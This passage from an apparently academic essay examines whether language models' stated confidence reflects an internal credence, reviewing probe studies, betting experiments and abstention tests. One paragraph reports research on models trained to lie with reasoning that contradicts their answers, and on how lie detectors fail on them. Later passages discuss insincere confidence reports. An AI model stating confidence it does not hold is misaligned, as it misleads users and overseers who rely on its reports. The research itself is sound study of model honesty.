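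If the measures all picked out one credence, they should at least rank answers similarly. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested this in five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Stated confidence and a probe's score had a rank correlation of only 0.086 across factual and mathematical questions combined. Different ways of asking for confidence also disagreed, as confidence given as a number from 0 to 100 had a rank correlation of 0.13 with a choice among five phrases and −0.07 with a decision to answer or pass.

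In the answer-or-pass version, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass earned nothing. Answering therefore has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, and a model with a credence of 0.9 should always answer. But when the models had stated 90% or more, they passed 27% of the time. Part of the disagreement arises because 87% of the stated numbers were 90 or higher, which leaves little variation for ranking the answers. The probe agreed moderately well with the consistency of the models' answers, but Ghosh and colleagues had trained it to predict that consistency.

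Probes can also fail when a model says something it doesn't believe. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models specially trained so that their written reasoning revealed beliefs that contradicted their answers. Probes and a detector based on token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had only been prompted to lie. A judge that read the reasoning was still right 82% of the time, with lies and honest answers weighted equally, but this was partly because the test favoured beliefs that could be read in the reasoning.

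### Four conditions for a belief

Instead of choosing one measure, one can ask what an internal state would have to do to count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions:

- Accuracy: on questions where the model should know the answer, the state is mostly right or, if it comes in degrees, does well on a strictly proper score.
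- Coherence: the state roughly obeys the laws of logic or probability, and rewording a sentence does not change it.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state works across subjects, such as geography and arithmetic.
- Use: the model uses the state to determine its output. If an intervention reversed the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry", the model should stop recommending an umbrella for the rain.

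No single condition is enough to make a state a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier examined probes that others had trained only for accuracy, on sentences without negations. On common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to 40–60% when the test included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". A state can also be coherent without being a belief, because "most Westerners believe this" is about as coherent a property of sentences as "this is true".

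A state can meet each condition more or less well, so having a credence is a matter of degree. The accuracy condition also ties credences to outcomes. A state unrelated to the truth would not count as a belief, so a model's credences cannot be wrong about everything. They can still be badly wrong about one kind of question, as they are in the two-topic example when the model's recall on a medical question is weak. Herrmann and Levinstein hope to identify beliefs on settled questions first and then use the same method to find false beliefs.

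### Inner causes or patterns of choice

Philosophers disagree about what a credence is, even in people. Mentalists take it to be a real mental state that helps to cause behaviour. Behaviourists take it to be a summary of choices. They rely on results such as Leonard Savage's theorem, which shows that if someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms, exactly one set of credences represents them as maximising expected utility. Keeling and Street think researchers who study language models mean inner causes when they talk about credences. Otherwise the researchers would cite consistent choices as evidence, and they would learn nothing from credences about how a model processes a question.

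Herrmann and Levinstein also looked for inner states, because in 2024 they thought that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal credences. It was unclear whether models had preferences, and one cannot pay a model for a good forecast, so rewarding its forecasts trains a policy rather than eliciting a credence. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, have since tried to infer credences from models' choices and reports together. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case they collected 16 responses, including a stated probability, bets and other decisions.

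Their statistical model gives each case one hidden number z between 0 and 1, which stands for the model's credence. The probability of choosing a given action is

logit P(action) = α + β logit(z),

where logit(z) is log(z/(1 − z)) and β is positive. The values of α and β can differ between prompts but not between cases, so z alone has to explain why a model treats two patients differently. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of the responses and used it to predict others. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80 to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order. Allowing two hidden numbers per case brought no detectable improvement. In the best models, a single stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive power that z had when they estimated it from all the other responses.

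This is good evidence that capable models act as if they had one credence per question, but it doesn't show what that credence depends on. Suppose a model stated 80% for every geography answer and 40% for every medical one, and used those numbers to decide when to bet, search and abstain. The method would estimate z at 0.8 and 0.4, and the reports would count as sincere even though the model had ignored how well it recalled each answer. So if we infer credences from choices, a group-average report can be a report of credence. Whether it is one depends on the model's other behaviour, which calibration does not test.

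### Dependence comes in degrees

A report can depend partly on a credence. Suppose the model in the example reports the midpoint between its credence and the topic's success rate. Raising the credence from 0.5 to 0.9 then raises the report by 20 points instead of 40. In geography, the model reports 85% when recall is strong and 65% when it is weak. In medicine, it reports 65% and 45%. These reports have a Brier score of 0.1775, which is better than the 0.20 for both sincere reports and topic averages, and no other weighted average of the two does better. Training on outcomes could therefore favour partial dependence. In that case, how much a report changes with the credence is more informative than whether it changes.

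It also matters when the model has the credence. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the stated probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A credence may therefore belong to a model in one conversation rather than to the model in general.

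Asking a model for a number may change the state that the number is supposed to measure. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) found this effect for emotional states, such as interest and wellbeing, in eight models. Asking a model to rate one of these states shifted the corresponding probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and asking about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as much. Where the probe and the rating were clearly related, the probe explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings when read before the request and 13.6% when read after it.

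Confidence might work differently, since Gemma 3 stores an evaluation of its answer before anyone asks for a rating. But if asking for confidence also caused the model to form a new credence, its report could depend closely on that credence and hardly at all on the state that had guided its answer.

### The functionalist reply

Functionalists define mental states by the roles they play, and a credence's role is to respond to evidence and guide action. If one state drives a model's calibrated reports and also guides its actions, a functionalist can reply that this state is the model's credence, and that the model has no further credence for the reports to misrepresent. Those who sharply distinguish tracking credence from matching outcomes cannot easily reject functionalism, because, as Keeling and Street point out, it is the simplest way to explain how a computer program could have the same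 kind of credences as a person.

Evidence suggests that some internal signals have this double role. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round, measured by the probability of its chosen answer, predicted its later abstentions far better than the difficulty of the question did. Stated confidence improved the prediction in all four models. Steering Gemma 3 27B's activations changed its abstention rate from 66.5% at one extreme to 7.0% at the other.

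The steering result is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers found the steering direction by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred an answer over abstaining with questions where it did not. Adding that direction might therefore make the model abstain less even if the direction had little to do with confidence.

To test the limits of the functionalist reply, suppose developers add a small predictor to the network in the two-topic example. They train it on graded answers until it outputs the four true success rates, and the model copies those rates into its confidence reports. The reports now get the best attainable score, but all the model's other behaviour still depends on the credences of 0.9 and 0.5.

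Next, the model must decide whether to answer or abstain. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses half a point and abstaining earns nothing, so the model should answer if its chance of being right is above one third. On medical questions with weak recall, the model reports 10% confidence but acts on a credence of 50%, so it answers and loses 0.35 points on average. The predictor is inside the network and drives calibrated reports, but it does not play the role of a credence because it guides nothing else. The critic network that Wu and colleagues used as a source of confidence is a real example of a predictor that can be disconnected in this way.

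Suppose the developers connect the predictor to everything the old credences guided, so that the model abstains on those medical questions, looks up the answers when it can, and refuses bets on them. We could reasonably say that the model's credence is now 0.1, and that its old state has become something like a feeling of familiarity that a person has learned to discount. The predictor would also have to respond to evidence. Its output should rise if a user supplied a reliable source that confirmed the answer, and a fixed table of success rates could not respond in this way.

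Many arrangements lie between these two. A model might report 10% confidence in a claim about a drug and not give the claim as an answer, yet rely on it when planning a treatment. The predictor would then play part of the role of a credence. Calibrated reports are compatible with all of these arrangements, so the functionalist still needs evidence about what else the state does.

### Acting against stated confidence

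Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found an "action-belief gap" in seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked the models for their confidence in answers to questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then had them bet at the site's odds. Nearly all the models could bet sensibly on a fair coin at unfair odds. On the real questions, each model bet on the side its own confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models chose the other side more often than not.

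The odds are evidence too, so a model might reasonably revise its credence after seeing them. But this would not justify betting the other way. If a model had reported 80% and the market odds implied 60%, any new credence between the two would still favour betting on "yes".

The models also failed to look up some answers they had little confidence in, and gave up some confident answers when a user objected. Better-calibrated models were only slightly more consistent in these experiments (average rank correlation of 0.17), though seven models are too few for a reliable estimate.

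Pal and colleagues suggest that the measures of confidence may miss the credence that guides action, or that the models may have no fixed credence. They suspect that both explanations are partly right. Each model mostly chose the same sides when told to maximise a different utility function, so something consistent guided its bets. This could have been a credence that its reports did not express, or a simple habit such as backing the market's favourite.

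Smolin and Wilder's results offer another explanation. They presented the same decision as a minimum probability for acting, as penalties for the two kinds of error, and as a bet. Weaker models applied different cut-offs to the three versions, and often required a higher probability before they would bet. One hidden number could still partly predict their choices. A model that states 60% but refuses a bet worth taking at 34% may therefore have a credence but apply the wrong cut-off to it. The differences had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose cut-offs they illustrate. Newer models may therefore show a smaller gap, but Smolin and Wilder did not test whether models look things up or stand by their answers when a user objects.

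### Confidence that predicts commitment

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a later prompt, each model saw its answer again and either committed to it, so that a fictitious user would see it, or replied "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. In the four models that did not reason before answering, the probability of the chosen answer's token predicted both almost equally well, with an AUROC difference of 0.015.

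Even ideal reports can have a gap of this size. Suppose the model in the two-topic example stated the four true success rates and committed to every answer above 50%. Its reports would predict its commitments perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Their AUROC for correctness would be only 0.84, again a gap of 0.16, because many answers with a 65% or 70% chance of being right are wrong.

Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the token probability could predict. In the models that did not reason first, the remainder still predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran concludes that part of stated confidence concerns commitment and not truth.

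However, a mistaken credence could produce the same pattern. If a model is overconfident in some answers and acts on that confidence, the excess confidence will predict which answers it commits to but not which are right. Kumaran accepts that a poorly calibrated estimate can still be a form of confidence. On that reading, the finding supports distinguishing between tracking credence and matching outcomes, because stated confidence follows what guides the model's decision more closely than it follows the outcomes.

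The activations of Gemma 4 31B fit this reading. Right after the answer, before the option to abstain appeared, a probe predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model answered, the probe for abstention reached only 0.68. Steering along the part of the stated-confidence direction that was unrelated to token probability also changed how often the model abstained.

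Caution could produce much of this evidence without any credence. A model trained to be careful about medicine might state low confidence in its medical answers and withhold them, whatever its credence in them. Changing the stakes can help separate caution from credence, because a larger penalty for errors should make a model abstain more often without changing its credence.

In a related test from their abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues told models to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. Abstention depended on both the threshold and the model's earlier confidence, as expected if credence and caution are separate. But the prompt's wording also mattered a great deal. With the original prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers used the most effective of 20 paraphrases.

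### Which versions of the contrast survive

One argument against the distinction is that developers can train more than a model's reports. If they also reward the model for abstaining, searching and betting well, the state that guides these actions will tend towards the success rate given the model's information. Once reports and actions both rely on that state, a different, hidden credence would not help explain either.

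A defender of the distinction can accept all this and reply that it describes a model whose credences have become accurate. As the disconnected predictor demonstrates, a model's good reports alone do not show that training has made its credences accurate. The reply requires only a state that guides the model's other choices and differs from the number it reports, not a credence hidden behind all behaviour.

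In this form, the distinction between tracking credence and matching outcomes holds on both views of credence. If a model bets, searches and abstains as if its answers had a 90% chance of being right, its credence is 0.9, and a report of 70% is insincere even if 70% of those answers are right. A mentalist would add that the credence must be an inner state that causes these choices, and researchers would need interventions to find it.

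On a stronger version, a model could have a credence that matches neither its reports nor anything it does or would do. Only a mentalist who identifies the credence by something other than its role can accept this. The claim would be very hard to test, because the methods for finding beliefs inside a model all rely at some point on what the model gets right or how an internal state affects its output.

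The sharpest version of the distinction assumes that every answer comes with one exact credence, which the report either expresses or does not. How well that assumption holds depends on the model. It is a fair approximation for the most capable models in Smolin and Wilder's tests. In the small Qwen models, a stated number, a choice of phrase and a decision to pass barely agree, so there may be no single credence for a report to match. One can still measure how well each report predicts a particular kind of choice, and a report might track the state behind one choice but not another.
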